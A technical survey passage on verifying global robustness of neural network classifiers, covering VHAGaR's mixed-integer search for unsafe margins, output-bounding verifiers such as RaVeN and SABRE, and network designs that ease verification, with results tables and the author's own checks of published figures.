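VHAGaR writes this search as a mixed-integer program (MIP), a set of constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, together with a quantity to maximise. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the unknown input x and one for x′. Its encoding comes from MIPVerify, an earlier tool for local robustness, and gives each ReLU a variable a that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. For the second ReLU of the tiny network, whose sum t lies between −1 and 1, the constraints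 on the output z are

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ t,  z ≤ a,  z ≤ t + 1 − a

When a is 0, z must be 0 and t must be at most 0. When a is 1, z must equal t and t must be at least 0. This encoding represents the ReLU exactly, while a zonotope only encloses it.

A ReLU that is always on or always off doesn't need the variable. The others are called unstable, and MIPVerify's running time can grow exponentially with their number (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*).

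To find the targeted bound for classes c and t, VHAGaR makes δ as large as possible under two conditions:

- sc ≥ sⱼ + δ for every class j other than c, so class c wins on x by at least δ.
- s′t > s′ⱼ for every class j other than t, so class t wins on x′.

With ten classes, each condition consists of nine linear inequalities. The program needs no extra ReLUs to compute a maximum and doesn't involve softmax, so having more classes barely affects the size of each program. It does increase the number of programs, because VHAGaR solves one for each target, going through ordered pairs of classes as TwoSafe does.

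### Linking the two copies

If the two copies were unconnected, the solver would have far too many on/off combinations to check. VHAGaR removes many of them by computing how matching neurons in the two copies must be related.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a network for 4×4 images that has four ReLUs in its first layer and two in its second. The perturbation blackens the top-left pixel, which only one first-layer ReLU uses. The other three have the same value in both copies of the network, so each pair can share one on/off variable. The ReLU that uses the pixel gives it a positive weight, so its value cannot rise when the pixel is blackened. It feeds one second-layer ReLU with a positive weight, so that ReLU's value cannot rise either, and the other with a negative weight, so that one's value cannot fall.

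Two copies of six ReLUs have 2¹², or 4,096, on/off combinations. The three equal pairs now have two states each instead of four. The other three pairs have three states each, because a ReLU that can only fall can't switch from off to on. That leaves 2³ × 3³, or 216, combinations.

In larger networks, VHAGaR carries these relations from layer to layer by checking the signs of the weights. When the signs don't determine a relation, it compares the ranges of the two neurons. If the ranges overlap but still allow a fixed order, it solves a smaller MIP to check whether one value is always at least as large as the other. It does this only for matching neurons, since checking every pair would take too long. The resulting constraints exclude only combinations that can't occur, so they don't affect soundness.

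How much this helps depends on the perturbation. A small black square leaves most of the image unchanged, so many early neurons keep the same values. An L∞ change may move every pixel up or down, so it gives no such relations at the input. For brightness, VHAGaR treats darkening and brightening as separate cases because the direction of the change determines whether each first-layer neuron rises or falls.

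### An attack without a starting image

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a small change that alters the class of a given image. VHAGaR has no given image, so its "hyper-adversarial attack" adjusts the images as well as the changes.

It starts from a dataset plus an equal number of random inputs, and selects 10,000 inputs of class c with margins spread from low to high. It then adjusts them all together in many small steps, to try to make each input's perturbed version belong to the target class while making the original's margin as high as possible. The spread helps because some inputs are likely to start close to the margin VHAGaR is meant to find.

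The highest margin among the successful attacks becomes a lower bound on δ, so the solver can skip every part of the search that can't exceed it. In an example on another 4×4 network, the attack starts from six inputs with margins of 1 to 6. When it ends, the highest margin among the successful attacks is 2, which is the exact answer.

The attack also supplies hints. If a ReLU is on in more than 95% of the successful examples, the solver starts its search with that ReLU on, and it does the same for ReLUs that are off. A bad hint can slow the search but can't make a proof wrong.

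### Closing in on the answer

The solver, a commercial program called Gurobi, keeps two bounds on the highest unsafe margin. Each better counterexample raises the lower bound, and ruling out part of the search can reduce the upper bound. A user can stop the solver at any time and still know that some input at the lower bound changes class and no input above the upper bound does, with only the margins in between undecided.

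The range for the untargeted bound runs from the highest lower bound to the highest upper bound over all the targets, so one difficult target can make the range wide for the whole class. If the solver finds a bound of exactly 5 for eight targets but only narrows the ninth to between 3 and 20, the untargeted bound could be anywhere between 5 and 20.

One MNIST experiment tests when a black 3×3 square in the middle of an image can change the network's classification from 2 to 3. The two copies of the network receive the same pixels except for the nine under the square, which are zero for the second copy. The first copy must score class 2 at least δ above each of the other nine classes, and the second must score class 3 highest.

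VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds met within three hours, leaving no gap. The same program without the dependencies and the attack left a gap of 10.1. Marabou, which can test only one value of δ at a time and therefore ran inside a binary search, left a gap of 86.6. Sampling inputs and attacking them one by one found violations only at margins up to about a third of the true bound.

### Results on ten-class networks

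The smallest network in the study has 20 neurons, and the others are larger than most networks in the TwoSafe experiments. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and all three datasets have ten classes.

| Dataset | Network | Neurons | Highest possible margin | Highest margin in the dataset, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, trained to resist attacks | 100 | 3.3 | 73% |
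| MNIST | fully connected, ordinary training | 100 | 2.84 | 45% |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 550 | 39 | 30% |
| MNIST | larger convolutional | 2,077 | 147 | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST | small convolutional | 550 | 66.8 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | small convolutional | 664 | 54.3 | 43% |

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen gave the solver three hours per MIP on a server with two processors, 2 TB of memory and eight GPUs. The next table shows some of their results, with bounds as percentages of the highest possible margin. A single number means that the lower and upper bounds agree after rounding.

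| Network | Perturbation | VHAGaR | Minutes | Marabou | Dataset sampling | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 550 | black 3×3 square, centre | 9 | 0.9 | 17 to 151 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, 550 | L∞, up to 0.5 | 98 | 1.2 | 1 to 207 | 24 | 2.9 |
| MNIST, 550 | brightness, up to 1 | 43 to 44 | 44 | 22 to 155 | 8 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 550 | shift of 1 to 3 pixels | 90 | 1.5 | 21 to 155 | 15 | 2.0 |
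| MNIST, 2,077 | L∞, up to 0.1 | 49 to 50 | 2.4 | 0 to 305 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, 100, ordinary training | contrast, factor of 1 to 2 | 3 to 34 | 172 | not supported | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞, up to 0.05 | 30 to 59 | 178 | 7 to 224 | 16 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | brightness, up to 0.1 | 17 to 52 | 118 | 14 to 130 | 2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | black 3×3 square, centre | 9 to 16 | 54 | 0 to 301 | 1 | 0.4 |
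| CIFAR-10 | black 9×9 square, centre | 31 to 48 | 85 | 0 to 317 | 7 | 0.7 |

VHAGaR has an average gap of 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and runs 130.6 times faster. Marabou's average gap overstates the difference because no input has a margin above 100% of the maximum, so an upper bound of 151% or 305% is no more informative than one of 100%. Capping Marabou's upper bounds at 100% would still leave gaps of 78 to 100 percentage points in the rows above, so VHAGaR is clearly better on these tests.

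Two of Marabou's results also conflict with VHAGaR's. For the 3×3 square on MNIST, Marabou's lower bound is 17% and VHAGaR's upper bound is 9%. For a patch of up to 5×5 pixels in the corner, Marabou's lower bound is 33% and VHAGaR's upper bound is 11%. An unsafe input can't have a margin above a valid upper bound, so either the two tools' averages cover different cases or at least one figure in each comparison is wrong.

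The hardest cases for VHAGaR were mostly changes that affect every pixel by an unknown amount, such as contrast, brightness and small L∞ changes. Contrast left a gap of 31 points on a network with just 100 neurons. But the L∞ case on the largest MNIST network took only 2.4 minutes, so neither the type of change nor network size fully predicts the difficulty. CIFAR-10 was also difficult, even though its tests included only occlusions and patches.

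Large L∞ changes are easy to handle for the uninteresting reason that any image can become uniformly grey if every pixel can move by 0.5. Unless the network assigns that grey image to class c, every input of class c is unsafe, and the bound is close to the highest possible margin.

### Where the speed comes from

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also report that the dependencies and the attack together make VHAGaR 78.6 times faster. This is the average of six speed-ups, which differ enormously:

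| Network | Perturbation | Full VHAGaR, minutes | Without the attack | Without either | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | brightness, up to 1 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 18.5 | 4 |
| MNIST, 100 | brightness, up to 0.1 | 9.2 | 18 | 34.6 | 4 |
| MNIST, 550 | brightness, up to 1 | 44 | 53 | 91 | 2 |
| MNIST, 550 | black 3×3 square | 0.9 | 0.9 | 180 | 200 |
| MNIST, 550 | patch of up to 3×3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 180 | 257 |
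| MNIST, 550 | shift of 3 pixels each way | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 |

The two large speed-ups occur in the cases where the change affects only a small square, and they come almost entirely from the dependencies. Both are underestimates, because the basic version ran out of time. In the other four cases, VHAGaR is between two and five times faster. The attack alone makes it 1.7 times faster on average, but is much more useful for getting a good lower bound within seconds.

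### Ninety pairs of classes

A full answer for ten classes requires 90 targeted bounds for each perturbation, one for each ordered pair of classes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen computed all 90 for the speed tests above and for four perturbations on the 550-neuron MNIST network. Where the main comparison overlaps with the speed tests, its bounds and times are nearly the same, so its figures are probably averages over the same 90 pairs.

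On that reading, checking all 90 pairs one after another would take about 80 minutes for the 3×3 square on the 550-neuron network and 66 hours for brightness changes of up to 1. The L∞ changes on Fashion-MNIST would take 11 days, and many bounds would still be far apart. The three-hour limit per pair caps the solver's total at 270 hours, or 30 hours if it handles the nine targets of each class in parallel, as VHAGaR does.

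None of the tests has more than ten classes. If each pair still took 0.9 minutes, a hundred classes would need about six days for one perturbation. The neuron ranges and dependencies can be reused for every target, but this saves little when the solver needs hours, because computing them and running the attack took less than two minutes in total.

Computing all the pairs gives a designer more information than a single yes or no. In the 550-neuron network, a shift of one pixel was surprisingly effective, with high bounds for many pairs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also divided the image into 4×4 squares and calculated how much an arbitrary change to each square could affect inputs that the network classifies as 0. The centre was the most vulnerable area, but a change to the background could also produce a wrong digit.

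### What the margin means to a user

Scores have no fixed scale, so bounds from different networks can't be compared directly. A margin of 3 is close to the maximum for the first 100-neuron network but only 2% of the maximum for the largest one. The tables therefore give percentages.

The percentages can mislead too, because the input with the highest possible margin may look like noise. In the 550-neuron MNIST network, the highest margin in the dataset is about 12, compared with 39 for arbitrary inputs. Many real images can therefore exceed a bound of 9%, or about 3.5. Bounds of 44% for brightness and 90% for shifts are, on average, higher than the margin of every image in the dataset. A guarantee with such a high bound isn't strictly vacuous, because some inputs meet its condition, but it doesn't cover the images the network was trained to recognise.

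A user could learn more from the share of correctly classified test images whose margin exceeds the bound. Computing this share only requires running the network once on each image, and the share would also allow comparisons between networks with different score scales.

For the 3×3 square, dataset sampling found unsafe images with margins up to 1% of the maximum, while the proven bound was 9%. The difference may mean that sampling missed some unsafe real images, or that the worst inputs look nothing like digits. Sampling gives only a lower bound, so it can't prove that images with larger margins are safe. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, get a formal guarantee from sampling by proving a weaker, probabilistic form of robustness. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the network.

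VHAGaR's margins can also reveal that some guarantees stated in terms of probability are vacuous. If no class in the first 100-neuron network can exceed a margin of 3.3, no class can have a softmax probability above sigmoid(3.3), or 0.964, on any input. A proof of robustness at a threshold of 0.99 would then cover no inputs.

### Later work

Technion's *Publications* page for Drachsler-Cohen lists six papers from 2025 and 2026. Judging by their titles, none extends VHAGaR to larger networks or to more classes.

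The most closely related work is *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, in which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) apply similar methods to privacy. Their tool, LUCID, uses a MIP to compare a network with a "hyper-network" that represents several similar networks. Like TwoSafe, it bounds the differences between matching neurons, whereas VHAGaR records only which of the two values is larger. LUCID identifies the inputs on which a network's answers might reveal something about an individual's training data. Protecting privacy completely when users see only the predicted class reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average.

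*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) also looks for a smallest safe threshold, using binary search to find the smallest safe confidence to within 0.05 for networks built from logic gates. Each step of the search requires a separate yes-or-no query. VHAGaR finds its threshold with a single optimisation per pair of classes, and an interrupted run still gives a valid interval for the threshold.

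## Bounding how far each output can move

VHAGaR and the confidence-based tools exempt inputs near a decision boundary. Another group of verifiers covers every input but doesn't require the class to stay the same. Instead, these tools bound how far an output can move between two nearby inputs. Output j of a network f satisfies the bound δ on a region D if

for all x, x′ in D:  ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  ⇒  |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′)| ≤ δ

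Here δ is a change in one output, not a margin. (Some of the papers swap the two letters and write δ for the input distance.)

A bound on how far each output moves can hold across decision boundaries because the scores of a ReLU network change continuously. In the tiny network, (0.499, 0.2) is "low" and (0.501, 0.2) is "high", but y differs by only 0.004. On any bounded region some δ always works, so the useful result is the smallest one. For the tiny network with ε = 0.1, the smallest δ is 0.2.

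### The first attempts

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver that later became part of Marabou, stated this property for every output of a network using two side-by-side copies of the network. The proofs succeeded only on small networks. A follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), put the limit at a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

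The second copy is only part of the reason. Reluplex avoids most of its work by showing that certain ReLUs can't switch between on and off. It can show this for many ReLUs around a single point, but far more can switch over a large region.

As a compromise, Katz and colleagues therefore suggested fixing one of the two inputs and bounding how far each score can move from its value there. This needs only one copy of the network, but it could still be slow. They tried it at five points on an ACAS Xu network, with ε = 0.018. Most checks took minutes. The slowest, a proof that no score moves by 0.03 or more, took over ten hours on one machine and two and a half hours on five.

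### Linking the copies at every neuron

The 2017 encoding connects the two copies only at their inputs and outputs. That is enough for an exact solver, but an approximate solver's bounds on the difference between the copies soon become loose. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) adds variables for this difference at every neuron, before and after the ReLU.

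As in TwoSafe, two straight lines enclose every possible output difference at a ReLU. If the difference d between the sums entering it can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the lines give

l(u − d)/(u − l)  ≤  output difference  ≤  u(d − l)/(u − l)

Replacing ReLUs with lines turns the mixed-integer program into a linear one, which is much easier to solve. To limit the loss of precision, Wang and colleagues keep the exact encoding for the neurons where the lines are loosest. They also divide the network into blocks a few layers deep and use the ranges of values and differences at the end of one block as the starting ranges for the next.

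Their worked example has inputs a and b between −1 and 1 and the output

max(0, max(0, a + 0.5b) − max(0, b − 0.5a))

With ε = 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Each inner sum changes by at most 0.15, so bounding the inner and outer ReLUs in separate blocks gives a bound of 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Using the straight lines gives 0.275. Without the extra variables, the method with separate blocks gives 1.5, because it uses only the fact that each output lies between 0 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues report 2.85 for the older encoding with straight lines. That figure must be wrong, because the same calculation keeps each output between 0 and 1.44, so two outputs can differ by at most 1.44.

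They tested the method on networks that predict cars' fuel consumption (Auto MPG), with ε = 0.001, and on MNIST networks, with ε = 2/255. The table shows some of the results, with one of the ten outputs for each MNIST network.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Time | Largest change found | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 32 | 5 seconds | 0.048 (exact) | 0.067 |
| Auto MPG | 64 | 50 seconds | 0.045 | 0.073 |
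| MNIST | 1,416 | 4.8 hours | 0.347 | 0.578 |
| MNIST | 3,872 | 3.3 hours | 0.453 | 0.874 |
| MNIST | 5,824 | 3.5 hours | 0.519 | 1.521 |

On the 32-neuron network, an exact mixed-integer solver took 74 seconds and Reluplex didn't finish in a day. Neither finished in a day on the 64-neuron network. For the larger networks, the "largest change found" comes from attacks on images in the dataset, so the true maximum lies between the last two columns. Those columns differ by a factor of almost three on the largest network.

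When a network's output is a measurement, users need a bound on how far it can move. Wang and colleagues study a car that estimates its distance to the car ahead from a camera image. They certify that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary errors gives 0.1298, and their analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the total error is below 0.14. The weak point is the 0.0730, because it is the largest error in their dataset and not a proven limit.

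### RaVeN

According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RaVeN (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) carries bounds on the differences from layer to layer and uses the same two lines when the ReLU could be on or off in both runs. When more is known about the individual runs, it applies tighter rules, much as VeryDiff does.

RaVeN makes a single pass and doesn't split the problem, so it is fast but often inconclusive. If its bound on the output difference is 0.3 and the user wants to prove a bound of 0.2, RaVeN can't tighten it.

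### SABRE: splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, the tool that Fukuda and colleagues built, adds branch and bound to RaVeN. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a ReLU is on or off. SABRE treats the difference between two matching neurons as a quantity of its own, which Fukuda and colleagues call a relational neuron, and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. It works as follows:

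1. SABRE runs RaVeN's method. If the bound on the output difference is at most δ, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, it runs the real network on the pair of inputs that the approximation suggests. If the outputs differ by more than δ, the property is false.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, SABRE picks a neuron and creates two subproblems. In one, the neuron's sum in the first run is at least its sum in the second, and in the other it is at most that.
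4. It bounds each subproblem with a linear program and continues splitting until it has proved them all, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

The tiny network shows why knowing the sign helps. Let c₁ and c₂ be the changes in the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The first ReLU is always on, so its output changes by exactly c₁ + c₂. The second ReLU's input changes by c₁ − c₂, and the two lines allow its output to rise by at most 0.5(c₁ − c₂) + 0.1. The total change is therefore at most 1.5c₁ + 0.5c₂ + 0.1, which is never more than 0.3.

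A single split on the sign of c₁ − c₂ removes the whole error. If c₁ − c₂ is positive, the second ReLU's output rises by at most c₁ − c₂, so the total is at most 2c₁, or 0.2. If it is negative, the second ReLU's output can't rise, so the total is at most c₁ + c₂, which is again 0.2.

Fukuda and colleagues compare the two kinds of split on a different small network. Splitting on one ReLU's state bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the sign of the difference at the same neuron gives a range of −0.067 to 0.15. This range is narrower, but its largest absolute value is still 0.15, so it does not appear to allow a smaller δ. It may also cover only one of the split's two cases. Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of every difference, so the range for the other case should be −0.15 to 0.067.

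### Choosing which neuron to split

A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of possible splits, and solving two linear programs for each would take far too long. SABRE instead estimates the benefit of each split from the dual of the linear program. The dual of a minimisation problem is a companion problem, and any feasible solution to it gives a lower bound on the minimum. SABRE computes one such solution in a single backward pass from the output to the inputs.

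The bound is a sum that includes separate terms for each neuron. For each candidate neuron, SABRE recalculates that neuron's terms assuming the sign of the difference is known, then splits the neuron whose terms improve the bound most. This takes very little time because SABRE already has the numbers it needs, but it is only an estimate because it ignores how a split affects other neurons' terms.

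### Why SABRE is incomplete

Splitting on a ReLU's state makes that ReLU linear and removes its approximation error, but splitting on the sign of a difference does neither. Even if we know that the input difference d is between 0 and 0.2, the output difference can be anything from 0 to d, depending on whether the ReLU is on in both runs, one or neither.

A network with one input t between −1 and 1 and the output max(0, t) − max(0, −t) always outputs t, so with ε = 0.1 its output changes by at most 0.1. But when t rises by 0.1, SABRE's constraints allow the first ReLU to rise by 0.1 and the second to fall by 0.1, giving a change of 0.2. Fixing the signs doesn't rule this out, because both changes have the right sign. SABRE would therefore never prove a bound of 0.15 for this network. Splitting on the state of each ReLU in each run would prove it with a few linear programs.

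Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because difficult problems usually contain more neurons than SABRE can split in the time available. They suggest combining both kinds of split in future work.

### Results on 817 problems

The tests use networks for ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs. SABRE always runs RaVeN first, so the last three columns count only the extra problems each method solved. Two variants split on the states of individual ReLUs but choose the ReLUs differently. Another splits on signs but picks neurons at random.

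| Dataset | Neurons | Problems | Time limit, minutes | RaVeN solved | SABRE added | ReLU-state splits added | Random sign splits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 | 42 | 67 | 12 and 9 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 | 31 | 54 | 23 and 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 6 and 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 | 10 | 23 | 28 and 31 | 8 |
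| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 | 9 | 33 | 24 and 23 | 9 |
| Total | | 817 | | 115 | 204 | 93 and 98 | 116 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. On the problems it solved, SABRE averaged about 86 seconds for ACAS Xu, 138 seconds for the smaller MNIST network and 396 seconds for the larger one. RaVeN's averages were 3, 6 and 57 seconds. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, SABRE used 47% and 39% of the time limit on average.

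The choice of neuron matters a great deal on the image networks with convolutional layers, where SABRE added 83 solutions and random sign splits added 28. Splitting on signs also beat splitting on ReLU states everywhere except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/256, the two ReLU-state variants each added 16 solutions and SABRE added 5, but with ε = 3/256, they each added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on signs gains little when the differences are already small, and that the CIFAR-10 network has many more ReLUs that can switch.

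They also tested 45 problems in which only some of the inputs could change. SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the inputs could change but only 24 when all of them could. Over the same range, the average number of ReLUs that could switch, counted across both copies, rose from 17 to 406.

The networks are larger than TwoSafe's 500 ReLUs, but the regions are much smaller. For the image datasets, each region contains only images whose pixel values are all within a fixed distance of one seed image's. That distance ranges from 2/256 to 12/256, and ε, the permitted change, is 1/256, 2/256 or 3/256, so the region extends only two to four times as far as the permitted change. These problems compare two free inputs, but they are closer in scope to local robustness than to a claim about all images. Wang and colleagues' MNIST bounds, by contrast, cover the whole input domain.

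Fukuda and colleagues test ACAS Xu on the regions from the original benchmark, with ε set to 0.1. They don't give the values of δ for any dataset, so a reader can't tell whether the solved problems rule out large changes in a score or only enormous ones. They also don't compare SABRE with an exact solver or with α,β-CROWN running on two joined copies of the network.

### From scores to classes

All these tools accept networks with many outputs, but each bound covers a single output rather than the predicted class. If a three-class network's scores go from (2, 1.9, 0) to (1.9, 2, 0), no score moves by more than 0.1, but the class changes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such bounds don't capture what users want from a classifier, which is for the class to stay the same.

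The bounds do imply something about classes, though, once they cover every score. Suppose no score can move by more than δ, and the network assigns x to class i with a margin of m. For any other class j and any neighbour x′,

sᵢ(x′) − sⱼ(x′)  ≥  (sᵢ(x) − δ) − (sⱼ(x) + δ)  ≥  m − 2δ

If the margin m is above 2δ, class i still has the highest score at x′. This holds for every input, and the condition is the same for any number of classes. If each score has its own bound, class i needs to lead every other class j by more than δᵢ + δⱼ.

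This also gives a confidence threshold. The predicted class's probability is never above sigmoid(margin), so any input with a probability above sigmoid(2δ) has a margin above 2δ, and the network satisfies the asymmetric property at that threshold. TwoSafe's symmetric property holds at the lower threshold sigmoid(δ), because one class's lead over another would have to change by more than 2δ for two inputs above that threshold to disagree.

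If a classifier has one output and a fixed cut-off, its class can't change when the output is more than δ from the cut-off. If it compares two scores, the gap between them must be more than 2δ, because each score can move by up to δ.

A verifier has to bound all n scores to use the result for n classes. SABRE's definition covers one output, so ten classes require ten runs. Boetius and Leue show how to check all the scores in one query by having the combined network output δ minus the largest change in any score. This puts the n comparisons inside the network, and the user must choose δ beforehand.

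### Why twice the bound can be far too much

For their largest MNIST network, Wang and colleagues certified bounds of 1.521 and 1.175 on how far two of the ten outputs can move. An input in one of these classes can't switch to the other if its lead is above 2.696, the sum of the two bounds. If 1.521 also bounds the remaining scores, a margin above 3.04 protects an input against every class, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. Attacks moved the two scores by at most 0.519 and 0.407, which add up to only 0.926.

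Part of the excess comes from loose values of δ, but even exact values can give results that are much too cautious. The derivation assumes that the winning score falls by δ while a rival rises by δ, but in a real network the scores may rise and fall together. Adding the same input-dependent quantity to every score changes neither the class nor the probabilities, but it can change δ greatly.

The tiny two-class classifier can be written with different pairs of scores that all have the same difference, y − 1. With ε = 0.1, that difference changes by at most 0.2, so a margin above 0.2 is always enough.

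| Score for "high" | Score for "low" | Largest change in each score | Margin required by the 2δ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y − 1)/2 | (1 − y)/2 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| y − 1 | 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.4 |
| y − 1 + 10x₁ | 10x₁ | 1.2 and 1.0 | 2.4 |

The rule is exact in the first row. In the last row, it requires a margin of 2.4, but the classifier's margin never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. Adding the two separate bounds fixes the second row but reduces the required margin in the last row only to 2.2.

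### Bounding score differences instead

A verifier can avoid this problem by bounding the change in sᵢ − sⱼ for each pair of classes. If that difference never changes by more than γ, an input in class i can't switch to class j when sᵢ exceeds sⱼ by more than γ. This γ is never larger than δᵢ + δⱼ, and anything added equally to both scores cancels in the difference.

Existing tools would need very little modification. The last layer of these networks computes weighted sums, so a user can subtract the weights for class j from those for class i to get a network whose output is sᵢ − sⱼ. To make the same change in SABRE's linear program, the user would replace the vector that has a 1 for the chosen output with one that has a 1 for class i and a −1 for class j.

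Bounding the differences between scores takes more computation because each unordered pair of classes needs its own bound. Ten classes need 45 bounds, whereas bounding the scores separately takes only 10. At SABRE's average of 396 seconds on the larger MNIST network, ten scores would take about 66 minutes and 45 differences about five hours, for the region around a single image. The verifier could reuse its initial bounds on the hidden neurons, but it would have to repeat the splitting for each pair.

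Even exact bounds on the differences can require too large a margin, because they cover the steepest part of the region, which may be far from any decision boundary. Suppose sᵢ − sⱼ can change by 5 where class i leads by 50, but only by 0.5 where the two scores are close. The bound is then 5, although a lead of just over 0.5 is enough. VHAGaR avoids this problem because it considers only pairs of inputs on which the class changes. A user of the output-bounding tools could reduce the excess margin by dividing the region and bounding each part separately, if the parts overlap enough that every pair of neighbours lies together in at least one of them.

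## Networks designed to make global properties easier to check

Every verifier described so far starts from a trained network, although some of the fairness researchers also adjusted the training. A designer can also choose a network whose structure makes global properties easier to prove. The designs below change the function inside each neuron, the number of on/off patterns, how steeply the scores change, or the arithmetic.

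### Solving for the lowest and highest output

General-purpose optimisation software can find the lowest or highest value of a quantity subject to a set of equations. Much of it searches by following slopes, so it works best on smooth functions, but ReLU has a kink at zero. In *Demonstrating a new evaluation method on ReLU based Neural Networks*, Tollner, Ziyu and colleagues (2024) write a trained two-class network as a system of nonlinear equations and inequalities. To do this, they replace ReLU with mReLU, a variant meant to be differentiable.

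The network has one sigmoid output. A value below 0.5 means class 0, and any other value means class 1. The user chooses an interval for each input, and together these intervals define a box. Each neuron adds two equations to the solver's problem, one for its weighted sum and one for its activation function. The solver looks for the lowest and highest output in the box. If both give the same class, every input in the box gets that class.

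When x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 1, the tiny network's output y ranges from 1.2 to 2, so the answer is "high" for every such input. This is a global property of single runs, so it needs no exemption for low confidence.

*A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks* (Grimm, Tollner and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for mReLU as (√(x²) + x)/2. Since √(x²) is the absolute value of x, this formula is identical to ReLU, including the kink at zero. Any proof therefore also holds for the original network, but the solver doesn't get the smooth function that the method requires. Adding a small positive constant c under the root would smooth the kink and change the function by at most √c/2.

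Grimm and colleagues also use Swish, x·sigmoid(x), which is smooth. A designer who wants Swish has to train the network with it, because swapping it into a trained ReLU network would change its outputs.

Tollner and colleagues tested the two-class method on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and on a dataset for detecting forged banknotes. They found that the number of neurons and the dimension of the problem significantly affected how hard the evaluation was.

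### From one output to several

A softmax network has one output per class, so it has no single number to compare with 0.5. Grimm and colleagues propose two workarounds.

| | Two classes | n classes, softmax | n classes, one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | one sigmoid output | n scores | one sigmoid output cut into n equal bands |
| Solver runs | one minimum, one maximum | n minima, n maxima | one minimum, one maximum |
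| Condition for a proof | both on the same side of 0.5 | lowest score of the expected class is above the highest score of every other class | both in the expected band |
| Training | as usual | as usual | regression on the middle of each band |

The softmax version drops the softmax, since it doesn't change the order of the scores. The banded version keeps the original method almost intact, but it requires a new network and puts the classes in a fixed order. The output is continuous, so moving from the first band to the third means passing through the second. The banded version therefore suits classes with a natural order, such as five levels of braking, but not classes without one, such as three species of flower.

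The experiments are small:

- **Artificial data:** three classes, two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the chosen box, the lowest score of the expected class was 1.43 and the highest rival score was 1.37, which is enough for a proof.
- **Iris:** three species, four measurements of each flower and the same hidden layers. The solver returned infinite or enormous bounds for every class.
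- **Emergency braking:** five classes from "do nothing" to "crash", with speed and distance as inputs. The softmax network has 53 parameters and the banded one 61.

A continuous network on a bounded box always has a finite lowest and highest score, so the infinite bounds in the Iris result can only mean that the solver failed. Grimm and colleagues treat this result as a useful warning that the network may be unsafe, but it is not evidence about the network.

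The braking example shows a weakness of the softmax version. For speeds from 50 to 60 and distances from 150 to 200, the network should answer "do nothing". The method couldn't prove this for the whole box, but it succeeded after Grimm and colleagues cut the box into three:

| Distance | Lowest score of "do nothing" | Highest score of "warning" |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 200 | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| 150 to 160 | 49.3 | 44.9 |
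| 160 to 170 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| 170 to 200 | 59.1 | 58.4 |

Both scores rise with distance, so comparing the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other compares scores at different distances. FairQuant would have the same problem with three outcomes, and the remedy in both cases is to have the solver minimise the difference between the expected class's score and each rival's. Four runs would then settle the whole box without cutting it, whereas the published method uses ten runs per box.

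In a second test, the car is faster and closer to the obstacle, and the aim is to rule out "do nothing". The banded network passed. For the softmax network, the range of scores for "do nothing" overlapped with the ranges for all the other classes, and Grimm and colleagues conclude that "do nothing" is a possible answer. Overlapping ranges don't show that, because "do nothing" is ruled out if some other class scores higher at each input, even if that class varies between inputs.

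It is also unclear whether these results count as proofs, because Grimm and colleagues don't say which solver they used. The ranges are sound only if the solver is guaranteed to find the true minimum and maximum. A gradient-based solver can stop at a local minimum and miss a lower one elsewhere in the box.

### Tracing classes back to regions

The equation method is used to find which classes occur in a given box. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the reverse problem of finding which inputs lead to a given class.

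For a ReLU network, the answer is a list of regions, at most one for each on/off pattern. In the tiny network, "high" has two:

- **second ReLU on:** x₁ > x₂ and 2x₁ > 1
- **second ReLU off:** x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1

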